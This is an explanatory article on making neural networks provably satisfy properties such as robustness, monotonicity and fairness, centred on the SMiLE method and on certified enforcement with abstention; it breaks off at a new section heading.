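# Guaranteed, certified and heuristic enforcement of properties in neural networks

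## Properties, counterexamples, verifiers and enforcers

Property enforcement tries to make a neural network obey a stated rule. The rule might be that a small change to a photograph never changes its label, or that a forecast of a machine's remaining life never rises as the machine ages. Ordinary training aims for good predictions on average but does not ensure that the network obeys such rules. Some enforcement methods rule out every violation, some flag each prediction that lacks a proof that it obeys the rule, and some only make violations rarer. Francobaldi (2026), in *SMILE*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Bologna, calls these levels guaranteed, certified and heuristic.

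### What training leaves open

A neural network is a function f that turns one list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, into another. It computes in layers, each of which takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A classifier, a network that sorts inputs into classes, outputs one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its prediction.

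Training sets the weights and constants. An algorithm repeatedly runs the network on examples with known answers, measures the error with a loss function and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. This procedure, gradient descent, usually finds a good solution but does not guarantee the best one. More fundamentally, the loss covers only the examples in the dataset. Francobaldi argues that even with ideal data and a perfect optimum, the result would carry statistical assurance only for the region that the data cover. Testing has the same weakness, because a finite test set can miss a rare input that matters.

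### Properties

A property is an implication that must hold for every choice of inputs:

for all x₁, …, xₖ: Q(x₁, …, xₖ) ⇒ R(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ))

Q is a condition on the inputs and R is a condition on the corresponding outputs. If an input does not satisfy Q, the property does not restrict the network's output. Four examples, adapted from Francobaldi, cover most of what follows. In these examples, the double bars denote a distance, δ is the allowed change to the input, and ε is the allowed change to the output.

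| Property | Q (inputs) | R (outputs) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output safety | x lies in a given region | f(x) lies in a given region | If another aircraft approaches from the right, the controller steers left |
| Monotonicity (decreasing) | x₁ is at least x₂ in the chosen features and equal in the rest | f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) | Predicted remaining life does not rise with time |
| Fairness | x₁ and x₂ differ by at most δ outside the sensitive features | ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ ε | Equally qualified applicants of different race get similar scores |
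| Robustness | ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ δ | ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ ε | Slightly different inputs get slightly different outputs |

Engineers already write requirements in this form. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes test problems from aviation. One set has ten properties to check on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to prevent mid-air collisions. Another set, from Collins Aerospace, covers networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft components. Its properties include robustness to sensor changes of 5% to 40%, monotonicity, and "if-then" rules that tie input ranges to an expected output range.

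The formula does not cover group fairness, which compares distributions of outcomes across populations rather than individual cases. It is poorly suited to physical laws expressed as differential equations. It also leaves out privacy and explainability, which concern how a model uses data and interacts with users.

Properties differ in how many runs of the network it takes to show a violation. Output safety is a trace property, so one input and its output are enough. Robustness, fairness and monotonicity, as the table states them, are relational, so a violation shows up only when two runs are compared. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) classes such specifications as hyperproperties, which are properties that relate several executions of a system. A standard way to check them, described in *SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025), is to join copies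 of the network into one larger network and treat the group of inputs as a single input. This increases the size of both the network and the space to search.

A property also has a scope. It is local if it refers to particular data points and global if it ranges over the whole input space. Fixing one input of a relational property makes it local. For example, fixing x₂ at a photograph x₀ turns robustness for a classifier into the property "no input within distance δ of x₀ receives a different class than x₀". This is local robustness, a trace property and by far the most studied one. Local robustness at a million photographs does not guarantee local robustness at another. Global robustness requires that any two inputs within δ of each other have outputs that differ by at most ε.

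### Adversarial examples and the distance δ

Interest in robustness grew out of the discovery of adversarial examples. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines these relative to an original input that the network and a human classify alike. An adversarial example is an input within a small distance of the original that the human still puts in the same class but the network puts in another. In one of the survey's illustrations, changing a single pixel makes the network classify a green traffic light as red. In another, two misspelt words change the classification of a medical record. This can happen without an attacker, since misspellings occur in medical records anyway.

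The distance can be measured in several ways. L₂ is the straight-line distance, L₀ is the number of values that changed, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. Most of the results below use L∞. When pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, δ = 2/255 means that each colour value of each pixel may change by at most two steps.

A computer cannot ask a human about every nearby image, so local robustness replaces human judgment with the assumption that all images within a small distance δ of a given image should have the same class. The definition also does not require the network's label to be correct. A network that labels an image of a cat "dog", and does the same for every image within δ, is locally robust at that image.

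### Verifiers and attacks

A counterexample to a property is an input, or group of inputs, that satisfies Q while the outputs violate R. A verifier is an algorithm that checks whether a given network has a counterexample. In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), a verifier can return one of three answers: holds, violated or unknown.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an invalid property valid, and complete if it declares every valid property valid. Liu and colleagues define completeness slightly more strictly, requiring that the verifier never answer "unknown" and never report a violation that does not exist. The two definitions of completeness differ only for invalid properties, where a verifier may answer "unknown" and still be complete in the weaker sense.

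A verifier can be sound but incomplete. Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is the absolute value of x, for x between −1 and 1. The output never exceeds 1, so the property "the output is at most 1.5" is valid. A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately finds that each lies between 0 and 1, then adds the two upper limits to get 2. Since 2 is greater than 1.5, it cannot confirm the property. A loose upper bound like this can stop the verifier from confirming a valid property, but it can never make the verifier accept an invalid one.

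Exact reasoning avoids this loss but takes a lot of computation. The problem is NP-hard even for plain ReLU networks with linear conditions, so no known method solves all cases efficiently. Ladner and colleagues report a test of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 local robustness problems for six image classifiers. With 1,000 seconds for each problem, 2,994 remained undecided, so a complete verifier can also return "unknown" under a time limit.

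An attack only searches for counterexamples, which takes less computation than verification. The best-known attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts near the original input and repeatedly takes small steps that increase the network's error, bringing the input back within the allowed distance after each step if necessary. A single counterexample refutes the property, because the property is a claim about all inputs, and anyone can confirm the counterexample by running the network on it. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the property holds, because the attack tried finitely many of a practically infinite number of inputs and may have missed a counterexample.

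Francobaldi's classification lists attacks as complete but unsound. This makes sense if a failed attack is read as the verdict "valid". Attacks are then complete because every valid property passes, having no counterexample to find, and unsound because an invalid property also passes whenever the attack misses its counterexamples. Researchers in formal verification therefore count attacks as testing.

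The competition's rules rest on the same asymmetry. When two verifiers disagree, the organisers accept a reported violation only if the verifier supplies a counterexample that they can confirm by running the network themselves. A claim that a property holds has no such simple check. One set of test problems, SoundnessBench, therefore contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks struggle to find, in order to expose verifiers that wrongly report that a property holds. Even a verifier based on a sound algorithm can give wrong answers if its code contains bugs. In the main track of 2026, Ladner and colleagues counted at least one incorrect result, or one reported violation without a counterexample, for eight of the thirteen tools. The winner had one, and an unfinished newcomer had 955.

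### The enforcement problem

A verifier that finds a counterexample has done its job, and the owner of the network still has a faulty network. Enforcement goes further and looks for a better one. Francobaldi states it as an optimisation problem with a constraint:

minimise the training error of f, subject to: for all x₁, …, xₖ, Q(x₁, …, xₖ) ⇒ R(f(x₁), …, f(xₖ))

Verification takes a network f as given and searches for a counterexample. Enforcement searches for a network that has no counterexamples and also predicts well, which is generally harder. An enforcer is any method that attempts this, even if it only partly succeeds.

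The two aims can support each other or conflict. Machines wear out, so a monotonicity rule agrees with the data on remaining life and may improve predictions when data are scarce or noisy. If past hiring decisions reflect discrimination, however, a fair model will match them less well than an unfair one, and this lower accuracy is partly intended.

Enforcement can act at different stages:

- **Before training**, by changing the data (adding rotated copies of images, say) or by choosing a network structure that satisfies the property whatever the weights turn out to be.
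- **During training**, by adding a penalty for violations to the loss, or by correcting the weights or the outputs as training proceeds.
- **After training**, by cleaning up inputs, correcting individual outputs or repairing the weights of the finished network.

Methods applied at the same stage can differ in the strength of their results. Extra training images and a purpose-built network structure are both introduced before training, but the images only make violations less likely, while the structure can exclude them. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) emphasizes this difference between encouraging compliance and enforcing it. It also distinguishes evaluating a model once from checking a requirement every time the model runs, and certified enforcement depends on this distinction.

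### Three measures of accuracy

Papers on local robustness report up to three accuracy figures for a classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and for which a chosen attack finds no adversarial example within δ. Verified accuracy, which many papers call certified accuracy, is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves local robustness.

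The true share of predictions that are both correct and robust lies between verified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack may be too high because the attack can miss counterexamples, and if the verifier fails to prove robustness that holds, verified accuracy is too low. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) therefore uses accuracy under attack as an upper bound on what complete verification could certify.

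The gap between accuracy under attack and verified accuracy varies widely. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) compares two networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with δ = 2/255. One was trained to be easy to verify. It reached 79.21% clean accuracy, 68.39% under attack and 65.08% verified, which leaves about three images in a hundred unresolved. The other was trained only on adversarial examples. It scored higher on clean accuracy (88.67%) and under attack (72.41%), but its verified accuracy was roughly zero. That figure is an extrapolation, because the verifier failed on each of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds and the researchers stopped there. The second network may well be more robust than the first, but this remains unproven.

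Making a network robust usually lowers its clean accuracy, and making its robustness provable tends to lower it more. At the larger distance δ = 8/255, *VanillaBench* (2026) found that published robust models for CIFAR-10 had 82–94% clean accuracy and 27–64% accuracy under attack. In its direct comparisons of robust and ordinary models of the same design, the robust model's clean accuracy was 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points lower. The easily verified network of Melis and colleagues had 53.69% clean accuracy and 35.84% verified accuracy at the same distance. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but the drop in clean accuracy is large.

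### The three levels

Francobaldi classifies enforcers by the assurance they give users. A guaranteed enforcer produces models with no counterexamples to the property. A certified enforcer produces models with a procedure that runs at inference time and returns, for each prediction, either a certificate that the property holds there or a warning that no certificate is available. A heuristic enforcer makes violations rarer but offers only statistical evidence of how rare they are.

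The thesis presents this division, like its classifications of properties and verifiers, as support for its own argument, not as a survey of the field. That argument leads up to a new guaranteed enforcer, SMiLE, so the division also distinguishes SMiLE from competing methods. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026), which covers systems that combine neural networks and symbolic reasoning, instead describes a spectrum of assurances from components trained without any requirements to components verified by design, and treats verification after training as a further option.

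## Guaranteed enforcement: a model with no counterexample

Francobaldi calls an enforcer guaranteed if every complete verifier, run on a model it produces, would fail to return a counterexample. It matters that the definition covers every complete verifier, because the thesis also counts attacks as complete, and a failed attack does not prove that the property holds. If every complete verifier fails, including one that reasons exactly about all inputs, then no counterexample exists and the property is valid.

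The guarantee covers every input in the property's domain, even inputs unlike the training data. In *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (2024), Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin trained networks to advise a household robot. Each network uses 28 facts about a room, such as the distance to the nearest child, to score how appropriate eight actions would be. One rule was that mopping the floor must not score higher than any other action when a child is within 0.6 metres. Only about 2% of the 11,050 examples in the dataset involved a child that close, and three quarters of those broke the rule. The finished networks satisfy it for every combination of inputs within the stated ranges, including combinations absent from the dataset. The guarantee does not cover inputs outside those ranges, which a faulty sensor might produce.

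Finding such a model by direct search is very hard, because the search must solve a verification problem for every candidate network. Francobaldi cites a proof that enforcing local robustness around even a single example is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Under a standard generalization of the P ≠ NP conjecture, enforcement is therefore strictly harder than verifying a ReLU network. Practical methods avoid the nested search by restricting the network in advance, correcting its outputs or weights, or reducing the computation each verification needs.

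### Architectures that cannot break the rule

*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) points out that some standard components enforce simple properties. A sigmoid function keeps an output between 0 and 1, and a softmax layer produces non-negative outputs that add up to 1. Both properties hold regardless of what the network has learned.

Monotone networks extend this idea to a whole network. If every weight in a ReLU network is zero or positive, raising an input can never lower a weighted sum in the first layer. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the same holds for every later layer and for the output. To keep the weights non-negative during training, a designer can store a number v for each weight and use v² as the weight. The network then stays monotone throughout training, whatever value gradient descent gives v.

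This design also excludes functions that the property allows. A ReLU network with only non-negative weights computes a convex function, whose slope never decreases. It cannot fit a curve that rises steeply and then levels off, although such a curve is monotone. This is over-enforcement, which means imposing a stricter condition than the property requires. Adding a second activation function that bends the other way, such as min(x, 0), removes the restriction to convex functions. According to Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, published monotone networks constrain the weights, the activation functions or both.

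The drawback of architectural enforcement is that each property needs its own design. For example, non-negative weights don't help enforce a rule that two outputs must add up to at most 1.

### Correcting each output

A projection layer can handle that rule for any network. It follows the last ordinary layer and moves a forbidden output onto the allowed set. For a single linear rule a·y ≤ b, the nearest allowed point has a simple formula:

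corrected y = y − (a / ‖a‖²) · ReLU(a·y − b)

For the rule y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1, a is (1, 1) and b is 1. If the network's raw output is (0.9, 0.5), the sum is 1.4 and the excess is 0.4. Since ‖a‖² is 2, the layer subtracts 0.2 from each output and returns (0.7, 0.3). A raw output of (0.4, 0.5) has no excess, so the ReLU gives zero and the output passes through unchanged.

Both a and b may depend on the input, so the rule can be stricter for some inputs than for others. The formula is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradient descent can train the network with the correction in place. The rule therefore holds from the start of training.

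Enforcing several rules at once is harder, because correcting one violation can cause another, and the nearest allowed point generally has no simple formula. Min and Azizan's method, HardNet, moves the output to a point, not necessarily the nearest, where each broken rule is exactly at its limit and the value of each satisfied rule is unchanged. Suppose we add a second rule, y₁ ≤ 0.8, to the first. The raw output (0.9, 0.5) breaks both, so HardNet returns (0.8, 0.2), even though (0.7, 0.3) is closer and satisfies both.

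The method needs at least one allowed output for every input. The rules must also be linearly independent, so there cannot be more rules than outputs, although each rule can have both a lower and an upper limit. With two outputs, for example, the allowed region can be a parallelogram but not a triangle.

Min and Azizan prove that HardNet's correction layer does not prevent networks from approximating functions that satisfy the constraints. If ordinary networks can approximate every function in some class as closely as desired, networks with the layer can do the same for every function in that class that satisfies the constraints. The theorem proves only that such networks exist, so training may not find one.

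In one experiment, networks were trained on 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2 and tested from −2 to 2, with forbidden output regions that varied with the input. The largest violation averaged 3.16 for an ordinary network and 3.70 for a network trained with a penalty for violations. HardNet had no violations, and its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the ordinary network and 2.36 for the one trained with a penalty. The constraints gave HardNet some information about the correct outputs where it had no training data.

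The result was less one-sided in a second experiment, where the task was to steer a simulated vehicle around two obstacles at the lowest cost. HardNet never violated the safety rules and had an average cost of 519. A penalty-trained network had a lower cost of 480 but violated the rules. A conventional safe controller satisfied them, at a cost of 948. The rules come from a known model of the vehicle's motion, so on a real vehicle the guarantee would depend on how accurate that model is.

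Many engineering rules are nonlinear, which makes projection harder. *ENFORCE* (Lastruccio and Schweidtmann, 2025) replaces a curved rule with its tangent at the raw output, projects onto the tangent, and repeats from the new point. For example, the rule y₁² + y₂² = 1 requires outputs to lie on a circle. From (1.2, 0), one step leads to about (1.017, 0) and the next to about (1.0001, 0). The loop ends when the violation is below a chosen tolerance or after a maximum number of steps. However, the method makes no progress from (0, 0), because y₁² + y₂² has zero slope there.

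Lastruccio and Schweidtmann claim less for ENFORCE than Francobaldi, who lists it as a guaranteed enforcer for any trace property. A single step is exact if the rule is linear in the outputs. For nonlinear rules, they prove that the violation shrinks below any tolerance only for raw outputs that start close enough to the allowed set, and note that a violation may otherwise remain.

In the paper's tests, ENFORCE converged. On 100,000 test points from a pair of curves linked by a nonlinear equation, the largest violation rounded to 0.00%, compared with about 17% for an ordinary network and 8% for a penalty-trained one. The layer added 6 milliseconds per 1,000 predictions. Tests on samples don't guarantee that a nonlinear rule will hold for every input, so the "guaranteed" label fits ENFORCE only where the rule is linear in the outputs. KKT-HardNet, a related projection layer, handles nonlinear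 rules with Newton's method, which converges faster near a solution but needs the rule's second derivatives.

Constrained decoding does something similar for language models. These models generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. At each step, a separate program identifies the tokens that could still lead to text in a required format, such as the data format JSON, and sets the probability of all others to zero. Every completed output then has the right format, although a length limit can still cut the text off early. The guarantee covers only the format, so an output that must give a dose in milligrams could still give a fatal one.

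Output projection works for trace properties, where each output can be judged on its own. Under a monotonicity rule, the values allowed at one input depend on the model's outputs at all other inputs, so there is no fixed set to project onto, and enforcing the rule requires changing the model itself.

### Correcting the weights

After each step of gradient descent during training, weight projection replaces the new weights with the nearest weights for which the property holds at every input. Consider the model f(x) = wx + b for x between 0 and 1, with the rule that f(x) must not exceed 1. A straight line is highest at one end of its range, so the rule is equivalent to b ≤ 1 and w + b ≤ 1. If gradient descent gives w = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the output at x = 1 is 1.4, which breaks the rule. The nearest allowed weights are w = 0.7 and b = 0.3, which lower that output to 1.

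The finished model needs no correction layer, so its predictions take no extra time. But the correction also changes outputs the rule already allowed. At x = 0, for example, it lowers the output from 0.5 to 0.3.

A short list of inequalities cannot express the requirement that a deep network satisfy a property at every input. DeepSaDe, by Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2024), passes this requirement to a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic and "for all". Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi count DeepSaDe as one of only two earlier frameworks that combined guarantees with generality. The other was the original version of SMiLE, and both were limited to trace properties.

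### Training against counterexamples

Another way to enforce a property on all inputs is to enforce it at a few, search for a new counterexample, and repeat until none exists. Zavatteri and colleagues do this by changing the training data. They train a network, then translate it and the negation of the property into constraints. If a solver proves that the constraints have no solution, the network has no counterexample and the loop ends. They call the result a certified network, though in Francobaldi's terms it is guaranteed.

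If the solver finds a counterexample, the method changes the network's output for that input by the smallest amount that satisfies the rule. In one of the paper's examples, a tiny network should never return a positive output for an input of zero or less, but it returns 10 for −3. The corrected example therefore pairs −3 with 0. The method adds this example and similar ones nearby to the training data, then trains a new network from scratch.

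For the rule about mopping near children, the loop succeeded for all fifteen combinations of network size and learning rate. Each run took between 16 and 65 rounds, and from 14 minutes to about two and a half hours. The error on test data hardly changed, from 0.059–0.066 before enforcement to 0.061–0.067 afterwards.

These networks were small, with at most ten hidden layers of ten neurons. In a follow-up paper, Zavatteri and colleagues identify the number of rounds as the most important bottleneck, because each round includes a full training run and a full verification. In the slowest run for this rule, verification took 5,772 of the 8,863 seconds. SMiLE reduces verification time by using a network designed to be easy to verify.

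### How SMiLE works

SMiLE stands for "Safe Machine Learning via Embedded Overapproximation". It splits an ordinary network into a backbone, which contains everything up to the last layer, and a linear output layer. Between them it inserts a mechanism that limits what the output layer can receive. A prediction has four steps:

1. The backbone turns the input x into a list of numbers, z.
2. Two bounding models compute a lower and an upper limit for each number in z. Together these limits form a box that depends on x.
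3. A clipping step moves any number outside its limits to the nearest limit.
4. The output layer turns the clipped list into the prediction.

The backbone can be as complicated as the task requires. The bounding models can be very simple because they only need to locate z roughly. In some of Francobaldi's experiments they were linear or even constant.

SMiLE checks a property without analyzing the backbone. Its counterexample generator searches for an input x and a point in the box for x that together violate the property. For a relational property, it searches for two inputs and a point in each of their boxes. This problem is much smaller than one that includes the backbone, because it involves only the bounding models and the output layer.

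The proof remains sound because clipping ensures that the output layer always receives a point inside the box, whatever the backbone computes. The generator has already checked every such point, so if no point in any box breaks the rule, the network can't break it either.

A network can satisfy the property even when the generator finds a counterexample. Suppose that z is a single number, the output equals z, and the output must not exceed 1. For some input the backbone computes 0.8, and the box runs from 0.2 to 1.3. The network's actual output of 0.8 is fine, but the generator can still report 1.3 as a counterexample. Training must then lower the box's upper limit or change the output layer to remove a violation that the network would never produce. SMiLE over-enforces in this way because it requires every point in the box to satisfy the property, when the property concerns only the point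 the network uses.

How much this matters depends on the size of the boxes. Ordinary training tends to widen them, since a wide box leaves the backbone free to fit the data. In small two-input networks trained without enforcement, Francobaldi found that about 15% of the reported counterexamples were false. The most effective penalties on box size reduced this to below 2%, with little effect on prediction error.

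In the same tests, the generator's running time did not grow with the size of the backbone. An exact search through the backbone could not finish within 300 seconds, even for networks with fewer than a hundred neurons. But that search used a general-purpose optimisation solver. Specialised verifiers handle much larger networks, at least for local robustness, so SMiLE's advantage over the best verifier is probably smaller.

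After the generator finds a counterexample, a projector removes it by making a small change to the weights. For trace properties, the projector changes only the output layer. This fails for relational properties because the worst counterexamples are pairs of points at opposite corners of their boxes, and the output layer can bring their outputs close together only by becoming almost constant. The relational version therefore also adjusts the bounding models so that it can shrink the boxes.

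Training for relational properties has three phases. Pretraining fits the backbone and both bounding models to the data, so that the boxes start out reasonably even and no lower limit lies above its upper limit. The main phase minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for the current counterexample, and the penalty's weight grows while the violation persists. Once the network resolves a counterexample, the generator supplies a new one. In the last phase, the algorithm stops using the training data and alternates between generator and projector to remove the remaining violations.

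Training can continue with any counterexample, so the generator starts each search with a short time limit and doubles it only if the solver neither finds a counterexample nor proves that the generator's problem has no solution. The algorithm can stop with a guarantee only after such a proof.

For trace properties, Francobaldi trained one SMiLE model for each combination of nine synthetic tasks and six output-safety rules. All 54 reached zero violation. For comparison, he also trained networks in the ordinary way on labels corrected to obey the rules. Those networks broke the hardest rules on almost 20% of test inputs on average, and on more than half in the worst cases.

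### The monotonicity experiment

Francobaldi tested the relational version on nine curves of the form y = x + α sin(ωx), with x between −10 and 10. The value of α was 2, 3 or 4, and ω also took three values, given as 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 in the thesis but as 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in the paper with Lombardi and Lodi. The models had to be non-decreasing. When αω is greater than 1, the curve falls in places, so the data violate this property and no model that satisfies it can fit them perfectly.

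All nine models reached zero violation. They followed the curve where it rose and tended to flatten out where it fell. Their R², a measure of fit where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.91 to 0.99. For each value of ω, the fit was worst at α = 4, where the curve is furthest from a straight line.

These scores are good, but fairly good scores are easy to reach on these tasks because all the curves rise strongly overall. Even the straight line y = x, which is monotone, has an R² of about 0.84 on the curve with α = 4 and ω = 1.0. The experiment shows that SMiLE can enforce a global relational property on single-input problems without ruining the fit.

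The models are also not strictly monotone. For any x₁ ≤ x₂, Francobaldi enforced f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) + ε, where ε is a small positive tolerance. The tolerance is necessary because the generator does not take the backbone into account. Since x ≤ x is true, it may select the same input twice and pair it with two different points in the same box. If the output layer gives these points different values, one order of the pair counts as a decrease. The real network cannot do this, because it always returns the same output for the same input. Without a tolerance, the output layer would have to be constant across every box, and the backbone would have no influence on the prediction.

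The output is therefore guaranteed never to fall by more than ε from a smaller input to a larger one. Because this holds for every such pair of inputs, small decreases cannot add up to one larger than ε. Whether ε is small enough depends on the use. In a forecast of a machine's remaining life, for example, a few minutes would hardly matter.

### What the guarantee leaves open

A guaranteed model may still predict badly. A model that returns the same output for every input is monotone, robust and fair, but useless. A classifier that is locally robust at every input has to be constant, so methods that enforce local robustness usually aim for certificates. In practice, the loss of accuracy can be less extreme. Zavatteri and colleagues also enforced a relational rule comparing how appropriate it is to mop near a person and near an animal. Most runs ended quickly with a small increase in error,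 but the worst took 136 rounds and more than 14 hours, and raised test error from 0.060 to 0.161.

The property may also be too weak to be useful. Francobaldi enforced fairness in models that predict law school admission by limiting how much an applicant's score could change if only the recorded race changed. He trained five models, with this limit, ε, ranging from 1 to 5. The scores are logits, which a sigmoid function converts into probabilities. With ε = 5, two applicants who differ only in race could receive scores of −2.5 and 2.5, which correspond to admission probabilities of about 8% and 92%. The trained model may treat the two far more equally, but the guarantee does not require it to.

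Training may never produce a guaranteed model. Zavatteri and colleagues argue that their loop ends with high probability, but acknowledge that it could run forever. SMiLE reached zero violation in all of its monotonicity, fairness and robustness experiments, but no theorem guarantees this result. If SMiLE stops early, the solver provides an upper limit on the remaining violation. For a relational property, adding that limit to ε gives a weaker property that the model is guaranteed to satisfy.

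## Certified enforcement: what a certificate and a warning say

Some properties are worth having at most inputs but cannot hold at all of them. Local robustness is the main example, since only a constant classifier is locally robust at every input. Francobaldi therefore regards certificates as the strongest realistic form of enforcement for these properties.

### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

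The argument has three premises:

1. The classifier gives every input exactly one class.
2. It is locally robust at every input, for some fixed δ greater than zero.
3. A chain of inputs connects any two inputs, with neighbours in the chain at most δ apart.

For any two inputs a and b, the classifier is robust at a, so the next input in the chain from a to b has the same class as a. The classifier is also robust at that next input, so the input after it has the same class too, and so on until b. All inputs therefore have the same class.

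With δ = 2/255 in the L∞ distance, each link in a chain of images can change every pixel by up to two of the 255 steps in its range, so at most 128 links connect any photograph of a cat to any photograph of a dog. A useful classifier must switch from "cat" to "dog" somewhere along the chain, and it is not locally robust at the images just before and after the switch.

Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, prove the same result for real-valued inputs by drawing a straight line between two inputs of different classes. The class must change somewhere on the line, and at that point an arbitrarily small step can change it. In their example, a linear classifier trained on five numbers between 0 and 1 switches class at about 0.6946. The nearest training example, 0.7, is about 0.0054 away. A check of the training examples alone would find the classifier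 robust for any δ below that distance, even though it is not robust for any δ at the point where it switches class.

Their proof shows that robustness fails at some inputs, which rules out a certificate covering all inputs but not one for a particular input. They therefore go too far in concluding that nobody can certify robustness and that any verification competition result of "robust" is necessarily incorrect. With δ = 0.1, their own example classifier is provably robust at 0.9, because every number from 0.8 to 1.0 lies above the switching point. The competition's local robustness problems also concern particular inputs, so a positive answer can be correct.

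### Testing the premises

Francobaldi states the result for continuous input spaces, but digital images are discrete. If δ is smaller than 1/255, the step between neighbouring pixel values, no other image lies within δ, so every classifier is trivially robust at every image. But the argument requires only chains, which exist once δ is at least 1/255. Izza and Marques-Silva also extend their result to discrete features, provided δ is at least the step between neighbouring values.

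A chain can still break if there is a gap wider than δ between a single feature's possible values. Suppose δ is 0.1 and a medical model takes two inputs, a blood value between 0 and 1 and a yes-or-no answer coded as 1 or 0. A classifier that uses only the yes-or-no answer is locally robust everywhere without being constant. But any classifier that is locally robust everywhere must ignore the blood value, because chains connect all blood values that go with the same answer.

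Accuracy and robustness may also be compatible because real classes tend to lie far apart. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, assume that realistic inputs with different true classes are at least 2δ apart, and cite evidence that standard image datasets meet this condition. They argue that a classifier can then place its boundary in the gap and be correct and robust at the realistic inputs on both sides. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, prove that some such gap is also necessary, since two inputs must be more than 2δ apart if a classifier is locally robust at both and gives them different classes. Otherwise their midpoint would be within δ of both and would have to be assigned both classes.

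The gap doesn't make the classifier robust everywhere, because inputs inside the gap also receive a class. One response is to ignore those inputs and require robustness only at realistic ones. Izza and Marques-Silva object that any estimate of which inputs are realistic rests on a tiny fraction of the possible inputs and may be wrong. Inputs that such an estimate treats as unlikely can also still occur. Attackers make this problem worse because they choose their inputs and have no reason to choose realistic ones. A deployed model therefore needs a check that works on any input.

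Leino and colleagues instead drop the premise that every input receives a class. Their model has an additional answer, written ⊥, for inputs at which it cannot certify robustness. Two inputs within δ of each other must not receive different classes, but one may receive a class and the other ⊥. A chain from a cat to a dog now passes through a band of images labelled ⊥, and the model can be useful on both sides of the band. (The "globally robust" of their title refers to this relaxed condition, not to a limit ε on the change in the output.)

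*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (2020) proves a hardness result for robust classification without abstention, then shows that classifiers that may abstain are provably robust in its setting. Its classifier gives an input the class of the nearest training example, measuring distance between the features that a network computes. If the nearest example is further away than a set threshold, the classifier answers "don't know".

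### Definition of a certified enforcer

A certified enforcer produces a model f together with a procedure C that examines one input at a time. C(x) is 1 if the procedure proves that the property holds at x, and 0 if it does not. The deployed model is then a new function g:

g(x) = f(x) with a certificate, if C(x) = 1
g(x) = a warning, if C(x) = 0

Mangal and colleagues write the same function with ⊥ in place of the warning, so the system never outputs an uncertified prediction. Francobaldi's definition returns the prediction along with the warning. A human reviewer may find that prediction helpful, but an automatic system should not act on it as if it were certified.

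C must be sound, because otherwise a certificate would not be a proof. It need not be complete, and most procedures fast enough for everyday use are incomplete. Some compute bounds on the network's outputs near x, while others search for a counterexample there.

A certificate covers different inputs for different properties. For local robustness, it covers every input within δ of x. For fairness, a certificate for one job applicant could mean that changing only the recorded race would change the score by at most ε. For the rule that a machine's predicted remaining life must not rise with time, a certificate at 1,000 hours could mean that the model does not predict a longer remaining life at any later time, but it would not cover earlier times. Francobaldi lists certified enforcers for all three properties in their local forms.

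### Online and offline certification

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) distinguishes two uses of a procedure like C. Online certification runs it on every input the deployed system receives. Offline certification runs it on a test set before deployment and reports the share of inputs certified, or the verified accuracy. A certified enforcer needs online certification, because its users must know whether each prediction they receive has a certificate.

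Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) give an early example of offline certification in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples*. They trained a network with one hidden layer to recognize handwritten digits. It misclassified 4.2% of the test images, and they proved that no attack changing each pixel by at most 0.1 could raise this error above 35%. But a user cannot tell from this bound alone whether such an attack could make the network misclassify a new image.

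An offline rate is a statistical estimate of the rate on new inputs. Mangal and colleagues prove that, if the true classes are far enough apart, no attack within δ can push a model's expected accuracy below its expected verified accuracy. The verified accuracy measured on a test set approximates the expected one, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error. With 10,000 independently drawn test images, the expected verified accuracy is at most about 1.2 percentage points below the measured one, with 95% confidence.

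This estimate assumes that the inputs the network receives in deployment resemble the test data. Lorenz and colleagues stress that this is difficult to ensure, especially when attackers are involved. An online certificate does not need this assumption because it is a proof about the specific input the network has received.

Online certification has to be fast, however. Mangal and colleagues cite results from 2021 in which leading verifiers took up to five minutes per problem and decided at most 80% of the problems for a small network. That is acceptable during testing but too slow for a car approaching a traffic sign. Mangal and colleagues argue that certification is mainly useful for networks trained with certification in mind, for which fast, incomplete procedures can prove much more.

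### How a certificate covers the unknown original

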